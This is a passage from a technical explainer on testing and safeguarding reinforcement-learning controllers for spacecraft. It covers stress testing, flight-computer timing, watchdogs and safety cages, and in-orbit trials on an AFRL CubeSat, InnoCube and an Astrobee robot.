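| Detailed simulation | Models of the vehicle's own parts | Wheel saturation and unexpected interactions between subsystems | Runs in Basilisk, an open-source simulator |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer and its software | Slow computation, late messages and interface errors | Ten tests |
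| Hardware in the loop | A real control board, actuators or sensors | Differences between real and modelled components | Eight tests |
| Physical emulation | A robot, drone or platform that moves like the craft | Real measurement noise, camera errors and contact forces | Skipped |
| Orbit | The real satellite in space | Whatever the models left out | Flight test |

In the hardware tests, a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board received the network's commands and drove a set of reaction wheels. The board sent its data to a separate computer, which simulated the satellite's motion. The team had not yet injected faults, such as a failed sensor, or measured the forces that the actuators produced. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how the network would cope with a wheel that responds 20 seconds late, as InnoCube's did.

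The team skipped emulation mainly because the network did not process images or other raw sensor data. An air bearing, a nearly frictionless platform on which a mock satellite can turn, would still have tested the use of real wheels to turn a physical body. Without that stage, the network did not turn a physical object until it was in orbit.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a controller fails once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 random runs have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Stress testing instead searches for conditions that make the controller fail. Hobbs and colleagues applied two kinds, combinatorial and adaptive, to the CubeSat's network in the simple simulation, where each run takes little computation. They do not report which failures, if any, these tests found.

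Combinatorial testing looks for failures that occur when a few conditions coincide. An example from NIST (2024), the US standards institute, has four variables that can each be 0 or 1. They form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 in all. The tests in the example cover 19 of these, or 79%, and the other five are where to look for problems. For an attitude controller, one variable might record whether a wheel is near its top speed and another whether the Sun is near the target direction. Twenty such variables have more than a million full combinations but only 760 pairwise ones, and as few as eight well-chosen tests can cover all 760. Those tests may still miss failures that need three conditions at once.

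Adaptive stress testing varies the disturbances during a run. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search repeats four steps:

1. A search program chooses a disturbance for the next moment, such as an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the controller respond.
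3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and reports whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program converts this into a reward and learns to choose better disturbances.

The search program can itself use RL, so one learned policy looks for weaknesses in another. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E,$$

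where $s$ is the state, $a$ the disturbance and $E$ the set of failures. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so the program can collect its reward step by step. Most early runs end without a failure and would teach it nothing about where failures lie. As *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains, the program then loses points in proportion to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing. For the CubeSat, this could be the smallest number of degrees by which the sensor cleared the Sun limit.

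The likelihood term keeps the search from settling on implausible disturbances. Suppose errors in a speed reading follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently from one second to the next. An error of $e$ then reduces the log-likelihood by $e^2/2\sigma^2$. If a craft would hit its target after either one error of $4\sigma$ or four consecutive errors of $1\sigma$, the single large error reduces the log-likelihood by 8, while the four small ones reduce it by 2 in total. The sequence of small errors is about 400 times as likely ($\exp(6)$), so the search ranks it higher. An engineer who tested only large single errors would miss this more probable accident.

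Lee tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system this way and extended the method to find failures that occur in one system but not in another. Spacecraft engineers could use that extension to compare a retrained network with its predecessor. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) combined the method with network verification tools to test a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The image disturbances that led to failure in their tests were more probable than those found by baseline methods.

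The search depends on the probabilities that engineers assign to the disturbances, and it can test only disturbances that the simulator includes. A failure may therefore exist even if the search finds none.

### Timing the network and the filter

A controller that works in simulation may be too slow on a flight processor. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues timed a network and several optimisation filters for the inspection task with a 12 kg craft. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. They ran the tests on three commercial Nvidia boards and one radiation-tolerant board, the Unibap iX10, with only the main processor running.

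The table gives times in milliseconds. The typical time is the average of the middle half of the runs across all settings tested. The filters received random commands.

| Program | iX10, typical | iX10, longest | Nvidia, typical | Nvidia, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.02–0.03 | 0.16 | 0.8–1.3 | 5.3 |
| Explicit filter | 0.12 | 0.42 | 2.8–6.9 | 147.7 |
| Implicit filter, 20 one-second steps | 5.4–5.6 | 9.2 | 12.4–22.0 | 63.6 |
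| Discrete-time filter | 3.9–14.9 | 60,000 | 14.0–36.3 | 578.7 |

The iX10 ran compiled C++ code and the Nvidia boards ran Python, so the figures do not show which hardware is faster. The discrete-time filter checks the predicted state at the next step instead of the present rate of change. This makes its conditions nonlinear, so it needs a general solver, which may take very long. The team stopped the solver at 60,000 milliseconds. In that minute, a craft closing at 1 m/s would travel 60 m without a new command.

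Dunlap and colleagues estimate that inspection requires no more than ten decisions a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. Their measurements do not quite support their conclusion that every arrangement except the discrete-time filter meets this limit, even in the longest times observed. The explicit filter once took 147.7 milliseconds on the smallest Nvidia board. An implicit filter with coarser steps took up to 543 milliseconds on another board, although its row of results so closely resembles the discrete-time filter's that it may be a mistake.

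A rare delay matters because the loop runs so often. At ten cycles a second, a delay that affects one cycle in 1,000 occurs on average every 100 seconds. At 1 m/s, one late cycle adds only about 10 to 15 cm of travel, which a margin can cover if the engineer knows about the delay. The longest time measured in a test may also be shorter than the longest possible time.

Retraining the network can also affect how long the filter takes. On the iX10, the discrete-time filter never took more than 62 milliseconds when paired with an eleven-input network, but it reached the one-minute cut-off when paired with a six-input network. Engineers should therefore repeat timing tests with each new network.

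These processors are also much faster than those on some small satellites. The inspection network has about six times as many weights as InnoCube's. If InnoCube's 40 MHz microcontroller took as long per weight as it does with its own network, one pass would take about a quarter of a second, not counting the time to run any filter.

### Emulating an inspection with quadrotors

The same research programme tested inspection with small drones in a caged laboratory. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), a computer simulated the spacecraft and a quadrotor flew a scaled-down copy of its path. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position. The team shrank distances by factors of 65 to 300 and sped up time by factors of 10 to 20. A separate filter kept the drone from hitting the walls.

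In six open-loop experiments, the network and its safety filter received only the simulated state. The drone followed the path but had no influence on it, so these runs were a way to see the behaviour, not a test of robustness. The team then repeated three of them in a closed loop, feeding the drone's measured state back to the controller:

- **Network without a filter.** The thrust chattered as the network responded to noisy readings. After one trip around the target the path drifted towards the laboratory wall, and the drone's own filter had to intervene.
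- **Collision test.** A classical LQR steered straight for the target, and the spacecraft filter had to stop it 10 m from the centre. In the open loop, the simulated craft stayed outside that boundary. In the closed loop it crossed the boundary, then settled around it instead of continuing to the target.
- **Network with a filter.** The craft again drifted towards the wall until the drone's filter intervened.

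In the collision test, the filter's assumption of exact measurements failed, and the filter prevented the worst outcome but not the violation. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using a robust barrier. They also conclude that the network and filter were robust to disturbances, which is generous, since each of the three closed-loop runs either crossed the safe boundary or needed help from the laboratory's own filter.

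The scaling makes the test harsher than a flight in one respect, because it magnifies errors in the drone's position and speed. At 65 to 1 in distance and 10 to 1 in time, an error of 1 cm in the drone's position becomes 65 cm for the spacecraft, and an error of 1 cm/s in its speed becomes 6.5 cm/s. That is almost a third of the speed limit 10 m from the target, which is only 22 cm/s. Shrinking the path further would reduce the risk of hitting a wall but magnify the errors even more.

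The network also ran 2.5 to 5 times per simulated second, although it had trained with one decision every ten seconds, so noise could change the command much more often. However, a drone has no thrusters, fuel limits or orbital environment. Each closed-loop experiment was also a single run from the same starting state, so the experiments can expose a problem but cannot measure how often it occurs.

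### What a handful of tests can support

The most useful discoveries for the CubeSat came from the ten processor tests, which exposed an error in the waypoint calculation and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Hobbs and colleagues do not explain why the earlier simulations missed these faults. They may have missed the timing fault because a simulator usually waits for the controller before it moves on, while a separate flight computer runs on its own clock. The developers corrected the faults and tested again.

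Ten processor tests and eight hardware tests are enough to find common faults, but they cannot show that a failure is rare. Suppose each test fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of passing all $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure probability that is still compatible with $n$ passes, at 95% confidence, is the value of $p$ for which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

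For eight passes out of eight, this gives $p=0.31$. A controller that fails almost a third of the time could have passed all eight hardware tests by luck. The bound is 26% after ten passes and 95% after a single successful flight. Showing that $p$ is below 1% takes 299 passes without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

Even these bounds are optimistic for the CubeSat. Hobbs and colleagues do not state that all eight hardware tests succeeded. The developers changed the controller between tests, so passes by an earlier version do not count towards the final one. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions are a random sample of flight conditions, but engineers usually choose the test conditions.

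Thousands of simple simulations can give a much lower bound, but only for failures that the simulation can reproduce. Hardware tests are more valuable as a check on the simulator. Each test records attitude and rotation rate throughout, so engineers can compare the whole path with the simulated one instead of just noting a pass. If the paths agree over the conditions that matter, the simulations become better evidence about the real satellite.

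For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend developing and stress-testing the controller in simple simulation, then using processor tests to check timing and interfaces, and saving hardware tests for final designs and high-risk scenarios. The CubeSat's eight hardware tests show why, since eight more runs of an easy case would add little.

### The result in orbit

In orbit, the network kept the 45° clearance throughout by turning the sensor aside as the Sun approached the mission direction. This moved the sensor out of its 30° region at about 1,250 seconds.

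Some loss of pointing may have been unavoidable. If the Sun and the mission direction are less than 15° apart, no attitude meets both requirements, because a sensor turned 30° from the mission direction, directly away from the Sun, is still less than 45° from the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues do not give the exact angle between the Sun and the mission direction at 1,250 seconds, so it is unclear whether the network stopped meeting the pointing requirement earlier than necessary.

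After the flight, the team reran its simulation, processor and hardware tests from the satellite's actual starting conditions. The pointing and Sun angles closely matched the flight data. Attitude errors typically stayed below 5°, and the largest discrepancies appeared while the satellite settled after large turns. This is good evidence that the models represented the satellite well in this scenario, but the team did not predict the flight in advance. Hobbs and colleagues consider that nearly impossible because nobody can know the starting state precisely enough days before a test.

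An error of 5° also makes the simulations less reliable near a boundary. If the sensor passes 47° from the Sun in simulation, the real one might pass at 42° and break the limit. Engineers would need a clearance of at least 50° in simulation before counting a run as successful.

### How the watchdog works

A watchdog predicts when the network is likely to perform badly or has left the conditions in which engineers tested it. The CubeSat's watchdog, BetterNet, reads the outputs of the network's hidden units. These outputs form a pattern that changes with the situation, and some patterns tend to precede poor performance. Engineers build and use the watchdog as follows:

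1. Run the network in simulation and record the hidden units' outputs together with a measure of performance. Here the measure was whether the satellite met both the pointing and the Sun requirement.
2. Fit a statistical model that estimates the probability of meeting both requirements from those outputs.
3. In flight, give the model the current outputs. It returns the predicted performance and an outlier score, which is high when the pattern differs from those in the simulation data.

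A low performance prediction with a low outlier score means the network is in a familiar situation where it often performs poorly. A high outlier score means the prediction is unreliable, so a cautious operator should stop relying on the network even if the predicted performance is good.

On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the sensor left its pointing region. The watchdog therefore gave early warning of a known difficulty. The outlier score stayed low, so the flight did not test whether the watchdog could detect an unfamiliar one.

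An operator might also get less than 350 seconds of warning, because that figure is counted from when the prediction begins to fall, and an alarm would sound only once it reached a set threshold. A higher threshold would give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms. One event cannot show how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

A simpler warning might have worked as well in this case. The Sun appears to circle the satellite about once every hour and a half in the orbital frame, so it moves at most about 23° in 350 seconds. Its path is known in advance, and a few lines of code could warn that the Sun was approaching the mission direction. Hobbs and colleagues do not compare BetterNet with such a rule. To justify its added complexity, the watchdog would have to predict failures that do not follow from the geometry.

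Some failures would not show up in the network's hidden units. DART's navigation data, for example, were badly wrong but looked reasonable, and inputs like that would produce an ordinary pattern. Engineers also have to refit the watchdog whenever they retrain the network, because the same situation will then produce different outputs.

### Shadow mode

AFRL (2026) announced on 28 July that a neural network trained by RL had controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. According to the announcement, the watchdog and the guardrails (AFRL's term for run-time assurance) ran in shadow mode, meaning they processed live flight data and recorded how they would have responded, but could not act on the satellite.

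The announcement and the paper by Hobbs and colleagues probably describe the same flight. Both describe an RL-trained network that pointed a CubeSat, with a watchdog and guardrails in place, and several of the paper's authors support the AFRL team that the announcement credits. But neither document names the satellite or refers to the other, and no source appears to confirm that the flights are the same. If the flight is the same, the announcement overstates the network's authority by describing AI as "directly commanding" the spacecraft's orientation, because a conventional controller carried out the turns.

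Shadow mode lets engineers test a monitor on the real flight computer, with real noise and delays. If the monitor raises a false alarm, the experiment continues and the engineers can correct the settings afterwards. But the flight did not show whether a guardrail could stop a bad command, whether control would pass smoothly to a backup, or whether the backup would recover the satellite. Hobbs and colleagues leave the full analysis of the guardrails to later work, so they have not yet published how often the guardrails would have intervened or whether those interventions would have been correct.

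Even a complete log would need careful reading, because a rejected command still takes effect in shadow mode. In the stopping example, a switching filter rejects the policy's second request for thrust towards the sphere. An active filter would then brake, and might return control a few seconds later. In shadow mode the thruster fires anyway, the craft can no longer stop in time, and the filter rejects every request that follows. The log would show a long run of rejections where an active filter might have made a brief correction. Engineers can use only the first rejection to infer what the filter would have done in flight. To find out what would have happened next, they have to restart a simulation from that moment with the filter active.

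A later flight could test the guardrail's intervention at little risk by setting an artificial limit well inside the real one. For example, the guardrail could be set to keep the sensor 60° from the Sun while the network still aimed for 45°. The network would then break the artificial limit in normal operation, and the guardrail would have to act. If the guardrail failed, the sensor would still have 15° to spare.

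## Flying inside hard limits: InnoCube and Astrobee

The guardrails on AFRL's CubeSat could only record how they would have responded. Two other learned controllers flew in 2025 with safeguards that could intervene. On InnoCube, software capped the reaction wheels and could switch the network off. Inside the International Space Station, a standard controller could take over an Astrobee robot from its network, and did so during one docking attempt.

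### InnoCube's first learned manoeuvre

InnoCube launched on 14 January 2025. Its team had trained a network with two parts, one for the reaction wheels and one for the magnetorquers. The wheels are unreliable below about 350 revolutions per minute (rpm), so the magnetorquer part was meant to keep each wheel near 500 rpm in either direction. That takes more than 2,000 seconds. At first the team could run experiments only during radio contact, which lasted about 12 minutes at most, so they flew the wheel part alone.

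On 30 October 2025, the satellite was about 149° from its target attitude and turning at up to 2.3° per second. The team had capped two of the wheels at 1,000 rpm and the long-axis wheel at 500 rpm, and had cut the torque to about 15% of the maximum used in training. The network had never trained with these caps. It still brought the error on every axis below 1° in 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

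Those errors are relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude, which came only from adding up gyroscope readings. InnoCube has no star tracker, and its other sensors were not accurate enough to check the estimate. A steady gyroscope error would make the reported figures too low, although Djebko and colleagues call them conservative because they include sensor noise. The controller would hold the estimate on target while the satellite slowly turned away. An error of 0.02° per second, the standard deviation assumed in training for one axis, would turn the satellite by 5.5° in 276 seconds without appearing in the telemetry. The flight therefore shows that the network could control the satellite's motion, but not that the satellite pointed to within 1° of a direction in the sky.

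The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) presents the test as the first in which an AI controlled a satellite's attitude in orbit. It also argues that RL automates controller tuning, which can take engineers months or years. The InnoCube team still did a lot of engineering, including measuring sensor noise in a vacuum chamber, estimating the satellite's magnetism from flight data and revising the reward.

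### The retrained network and the PD law

The first network had trained without a limit on rotation speed, so on a large turn it might have exceeded 20° per second and triggered a shutdown. The team therefore added the flight limits to the simulator and trained the network further. They started the simulated wheels at rest, gave the satellite an initial spin of up to 5° per second about each axis, and raised the assumed error in cancelling the satellite's magnetism from 10% to 25%.

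On 17 December, the retrained network flew seven manoeuvres two minutes apart. The first began from the satellite's current attitude and the other six were identical turns of 120°. Two days earlier, InnoCube's PD law had flown the same sequence. The table shows how many seconds each controller took to bring every axis within 1° of its target and keep it there for at least 15 seconds.

| Manoeuvre | Network in orbit | Network in simulation | PD law in orbit |
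|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 14 | Did not settle |
| 2 | 92 | 38 | Did not settle |
| 3 | 66 | 38 | 66 |
| 4 | 44 | 36 | Did not settle |
| 5 | 96 | 38 | 72 |
| 6 | 74 | 38 | 74 |
| 7 | 44 | 36 | Did not settle |

The network settled every time, and its error then stayed below 1°, close to what the simulator had predicted. But the same turns took 69 seconds on average in orbit, compared with 37 in simulation, and the times varied far more.

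The wheels probably account for much of this difference. When a satellite is at rest, its wheels hold all its angular momentum. InnoCube usually had little momentum to store, so a successful turn ended with the wheels spinning slowly, in the range where they respond worst. On 8 December, the network commanded torque from one wheel, which did nothing for several seconds and then jumped in speed. This happened again moments later, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. On 13 December, the three wheels started one after another while the satellite was already spinning at 6° per second, yet it settled in 58 seconds. The network had not been trained on either fault.

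The PD law settled in only three of the seven manoeuvres. In a second test with six different turns, it settled in two, while the network settled in all six. Every PD manoeuvre counted as settled only after the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8° in the first test and 2.0° in the second. They describe the PD results as a reference rather than a competition, since nobody had tuned that law for high performance.

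Most of the PD law's error was about the long axis, and the published gains suggest a reason. In the simulator, a wheel cannot deliver less than $1.5\times10^{-5}$ N m. With the satellite at rest, the law's command about the long axis falls below that value when

$$\sin(\theta/2)<\frac{1.5\times10^{-5}}{0.2\times3.99\times10^{-3}}=0.0188,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta<2.2^\circ.$$

If the real wheels have the same threshold, they would not respond to the law's commands to correct smaller errors. In one manoeuvre, the satellite stayed between 1.8° and 2.0° off target about this axis for 80 seconds, as expected under this explanation. Roughly doubling the gain would lower the threshold to 1°, and an integral term would keep increasing the command until the wheel responded. The network's better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that learned control is better than classical control. When the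 satellite did settle under the PD law, it settled about as fast as under the network, with smoother commands.

Djebko and colleagues report settling times for 16 learned manoeuvres, all successful. By the calculation used for the CubeSat's ground tests, 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

### What the safety cage did

A safety cage is a set of fixed rules on actuators and telemetry that clip commands or switch the learned controller off. InnoCube's cage follows a proposal in the European handbook on machine learning for space. The team's failure analysis found three main ways the satellite could end up spinning too fast: a faulty controller could misuse the wheels, the wheels could lose power while storing momentum, or the magnetorquers could apply torque in the wrong direction for too long.

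The cage had four parts:

- Software clipped the wheels' torque and speed. After the first tests, the team raised the torque cap from 50 to 100 rpm per second and the speed caps to 1,500, 1,500 and 700 rpm.
- Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.
- A monitor ran in parallel with the control loop and compared the telemetry with limits that operators had set.
- If the satellite broke a limit, for example by turning faster than 20° per second about any axis, the software disabled the controller and stopped sending commands to the actuators. It switched the wheels off some time later, and only an operator could restart the experiment.

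The clipping took effect during the first manoeuvre because the network had learned to use far more torque than the cap allowed. The monitor never had to switch the network off, so the flights did not test the shutdown.

The monitor is independent of the network, except that both rely on the satellite's gyroscopes. A gyroscope stuck at a low reading could prevent both from detecting a dangerous spin, much as DART's bad navigation data made its collision-avoidance function ineffective. Operators can also change the limits by telecommand, which is convenient, but a mistyped value could disable the protection.

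### How fast the network could spin the satellite

Djebko and colleagues explain that the caps bound the satellite's rotation even when a wheel reaches its maximum speed, but they do not give the bound. It follows from the conservation of angular momentum. A wheel cannot create momentum, so if it gains some in one direction, the body must gain an equal amount in the other. If everything starts at rest, the total is zero and stays zero about every axis:

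$$J_i\,\omega_i+J_w\,\Omega_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\omega_i|\le\frac{J_w\,\Omega_{i,\max}}{J_i}.$$

Here $J_i$ is the satellite's moment of inertia about axis $i$, $\omega_i$ its rotation rate, $J_w=5.68\times10^{-5}$ kg m² the wheel's inertia and $\Omega_i$ the wheel's speed. For the first short axis, 1,500 rpm is 157 radians per second, and

$$|\omega_1|\le\frac{5.68\times10^{-5}\times157}{0.0428}=0.208\ \text{rad/s}=11.9^\circ\text{ per second}.$$

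The same calculation gives 12.1° per second for the other short axis and 24.2° for the long one. These bounds hold for any sequence of commands, even if the network uses all three wheels at once, and can be calculated without knowing the network's weights. Without the caps, the bounds would be about 40° per second for a short axis and 175° for the long one.

The long-axis bound exceeds the shutdown limit, so the rate monitor is still necessary. A cap of 578 rpm would lower the bound to the limit of 20° per second. The first test's cap of 500 rpm kept the bound below the limit, at 17.3° per second, but the later cap of 700 rpm does not. However, the torque cap gives the monitor more time. From rest, the satellite would take 5.8 seconds to reach 20° per second about its long axis, compared with 1.7 seconds at full torque.

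The bound is higher if the satellite starts out spinning. Without outside torque, the total angular momentum stays constant in magnitude, but it can shift between the satellite's axes as the satellite turns. The moment of inertia about the long axis is less than a quarter of that about a short one, so angular momentum that produces 1° per second about a short axis can produce 4.3° per second about the long one.

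Magnetic torque adds momentum from outside. If $H_0$ is the total momentum at the start, $\mu$ the satellite's uncancelled magnetic moment, $B$ the strength of the Earth's field and $t$ the time, then

$$|\omega_i|\le\frac{J_w\,\Omega_{i,\max}+H_0+\mu B t}{J_i}.$$

The team expected to cancel all of the body's 0.46 A m² magnetic moment with two sets of magnetorquers, but for safety reasons they ran only one set, which can cancel about 0.35 A m² along each axis. The remaining moment of about 0.11 A m² produces a torque of up to $4.9\times10^{-6}$ N m in a field of 45 microtesla. Over 15 minutes, this torque can add 0.0044 N m s of momentum, half of what a short-axis wheel stores at its cap.

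The table gives the resulting bounds in degrees per second. The second row uses the satellite's spin at the start of the 17 December test, which was at most 1.5° per second about any axis.

| Conditions | First short axis | Second short axis | Long axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest, no outside torque | 11.9 | 12.1 | 24.2 |
| With the initial spin | 13.3 | 13.5 | 30.2 |
| With the spin and 15 minutes of leftover magnetic torque | 19.2 | 19.5 | 55.9 |
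| The same, if the magnetorquers cancel nothing | 38.5 | 39.1 | 140 |

The last two rows are pessimistic because they are calculated as if the magnetic torque always pushed in the worst direction. The time limit matters because the magnetic term grows with time. With one set of magnetorquers working, the short-axis bounds would pass 20° per second after about 16 minutes.

### Why switching off was safe here

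Switching a controller off works as a fallback only if the satellite is safe without one. InnoCube generates power even while tumbling. It was not flying close to another spacecraft, and its other equipment did not need precise pointing during the experiments. A shutdown would therefore have ended that experiment early but done little other harm.

Idling does not always stop the spin, though. If the wheels alone caused it, the body's spin dies away as friction slows the wheels, because the total momentum is still zero. If the momentum came from outside, switching the wheels off makes the spin worse. For example, even if the network holds the satellite perfectly still, the long-axis wheel may reach 700 rpm as it absorbs magnetic disturbances. When the wheel loses power, its momentum passes to the body, which could end up turning at 24.2° per second. Operators can prevent this by using the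 magnetorquers to slow the wheels before switching them off.

### A learned controller inside the space station

On 27 May 2025, five months before InnoCube's first learned manoeuvre, a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) used an RL policy to fly an Astrobee, the type of robot on which Stanford's researchers had tested their warm starts. The robot is about 30 cm wide and moves through the cabin air with electric fans. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the flight as the first RL control of a free-flying robot in space.

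The network replaced the part of Astrobee's software that computes force and torque. It received the robot's position and orientation errors and its linear and angular velocities, and returned three forces and three torques. The rest of the software still estimated the robot's position and converted the forces into fan settings. Unlike InnoCube's network, Astrobee's controlled position as well as attitude.

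Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained Astrobee's control network in stages, a method called curriculum learning. In the first of 22 levels, the simulated robot only had to move half a metre without turning. Later levels varied the goal, and then the robot's mass, since the team did not know whether it would be carrying equipment. A manoeuvre counted as successful if the robot ended within 10 cm and 20° of its goal. The network succeeded in 92% of simulated runs, compared with less than 10% for one trained without the stages.

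These tolerances are wide for a robot 30 cm across, yet the chosen network missed them in 8% of simulated runs. NASA's standard controller was more accurate than the network, both in simulation and in ground tests on a granite table, and it handled changes in mass about as well. The experiment therefore showed that RL could control the robot, but not that it had an advantage over the standard controller.

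### The docking attempt that failed

The team had about seven minutes on the station. The network undocked the robot, turned it 20° one way and back, moved it half a metre, and brought it to a point in front of the dock. The undocking move fell short of its half-metre target but stayed within tolerance.

During the docking attempt that followed, the robot's position error exceeded the threshold the team had set for the network, so the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded while the station was out of contact with the ground. The research paper contradicts NRL's own announcement, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025), which describes a five-minute test in which the algorithms performed "flawlessly on their first attempt".

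This handover is the only time in the three flights that a safeguard took control from a learned policy. It worked like the Simplex architecture, except that the monitor measured how far the robot had strayed, not whether it could still stop before hitting something. A threshold on how far the robot strays protects it only if it still has room to recover after crossing that threshold.

Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from their data, but they suspect that the station's motion led to an error in the robot's position estimates. If so, the network may have been responding correctly to bad data. The standard controller, which served as the backup, used the same estimates. It may have recovered because holding still is less demanding than docking or because the error was brief, so this one recovery does not show that it would cope with a lasting navigation fault.

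### How the cabin protected the robot

To encourage the network to fly slowly, the team also penalised high speeds during training, as Roxana Leontie of NRL explains in GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*. Like InnoCube's reward, this penalty made fast motion less likely but did not rule it out. Leontie mentions control barrier functions as a possible addition.

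Much of the remaining protection came from the robot and its surroundings. Protective cages enclose the fans, and NASA's *Astrobee Guest Science* (2016) lists built-in bumpers that protect equipment in an impact. Slides from ROSCon (2018), a conference for robot programmers, describe route planners that limit speed and acceleration, avoid forbidden zones and stop for obstacles. A planner limits the path given to the controller, so it cannot by itself keep a faulty controller on that path. The simulated training room contained no obstacles, so the network had not learned to avoid them.

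If every safeguard had failed, the robot would probably have bumped into a wall at low speed, and an astronaut could have retrieved it. It carried no propellant to waste, and the cabin walls kept it from drifting away.

### A checker for planned commands

A 2026 flight used a similar arrangement higher in the control stack. On 24 August, Shield AI (2026) announced that its Hivemind software had run on a NOVI Space satellite. Hivemind planned imaging and pointing for that satellite and five simulated ones while balancing battery charge and the satellite's health. SAFE, separate software from Sedaro, checked the proposed commands using an onboard model of the spacecraft. In 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands that SAFE had approved.

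Shield AI does not state whether Hivemind's planner was trained with RL, how many commands SAFE rejected, or what the satellite did after a rejection. The flight shows that an onboard checker can work alongside an autonomous planner for a day, but not how well the checker catches bad commands.

### Which protections would survive a docking mission

On a satellite approaching another one, wheel caps would still limit how fast the network could spin the craft, although the thrusters could add momentum of their own. Position has no equivalent limit, because a wheel can only exchange momentum with the satellite's body, while a thruster expels propellant and can keep adding speed until the tank is empty. The 12 kg inspection craft's fuel allowance permits a speed change of 20 m/s. Even if engineers cut the network's share to 0.05 m/s, a craft starting at rest 10 m from its target could reach it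 in a little over three minutes, because a low speed still closes the gap eventually.

Idling fails for the same reason. The nearest safe equivalent is a drift path that software has already checked for collisions. Unless such a path is available throughout the approach, a timer like InnoCube's could create a hazard by switching the controller off partway through. A fixed speed threshold for shutdown would not be enough either, because the safe speed falls as the craft gets closer.

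The handover to a classical controller is more useful, but the switch would have to happen while the craft could still stop. The monitor would therefore need to check whether the craft is still in the safe set instead of waiting for a large position error. It would also need a source of navigation data separate from the network's, which neither InnoCube nor Astrobee appears to have had.

Astrobee could make a second attempt because it could wait in place. A satellite directly ahead of or behind its target in a circular orbit can also wait with little thrust. Anywhere else near the target, it needs working thrusters and accurate navigation to hold its position, and a fault in either may have ended its first attempt.

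## Making the case to a space agency

The first learned controllers flew where a failure would do little harm. To fly one on a more valuable mission, engineers have to persuade a space agency with a safety case. This sets out claims about the spacecraft, the evidence for each claim and the doubts that remain. The agency compares the case with software standards written for conventional code.

### Why agencies have been slow

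Agencies have flown autonomous software for decades, so their reluctance concerns learned control more than autonomy in general. In 1998, NASA launched Deep Space One, whose software navigated it to its target and, in one experiment, ran the spacecraft without human supervision for a total of 24 hours. Orbital Express captured and refuelled another satellite in 2007. Hobbs and colleagues list these missions in their account of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), the AFRL research programme behind the CubeSat's network. They consider STARS unusual because it proposes to control a vehicle's motion with a neural network.

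One well-documented reason is that an error on a satellite could destroy billions of dollars of economic value and endanger soldiers who rely on its images and communications, according to AFRL's fact sheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)*.

Opportunities to test are also scarce. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, point out that no ground facility can fully reproduce the conditions of space and that tests in orbit are expensive. A failed test could cause a collision whose debris causes more collisions, which discourages launching a prototype purely to test it.

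Verification rules are another obstacle. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of ESA, national agencies and industry, sets Europe's common standards for space projects. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges that ECSS software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems.

Tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it is harder for a neural network than showing that the network is deterministic, since a network with fixed weights already is. An engineer can trace "the satellite shall not turn faster than 20° per second" to a few lines of InnoCube's safety cage, but not to any of its network's roughly 11,000 weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help much either, because a network's program mostly repeats multiplications and additions, so a single run can exercise nearly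 every line.

Other common explanations have weaker support. Slow processors rule out some designs, but InnoCube's network ran easily on a 40 MHz microcontroller with 256 kB of memory. The larger inspection network that Dunlap and colleagues timed would need slightly more than 256 kB just to store its weights at four bytes each, though engineers could reduce this by storing them at lower precision.

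Radiation can flip bits in memory. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$. Software can detect the change with a checksum and reload a clean copy of the weights. Any claim that radiation has kept a learned controller from flying is conjecture.

Classical controllers already meet many missions' needs, and ECSS advises that projects can generally avoid machine learning where mathematical models exist. Such models describe a satellite's rotation well. Practical problems also matter, as they did for HOPAS on OPS-SAT.

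Most of these explanations come from people who develop autonomous systems or write guidelines for them. The explanations describe real obstacles, but not why an agency turned down a particular controller.

### The trust gap

Hobbs and colleagues call the combined result a "trust gap". Agencies don't trust learned controllers because the controllers have had too little testing, and this lack of trust limits further testing.

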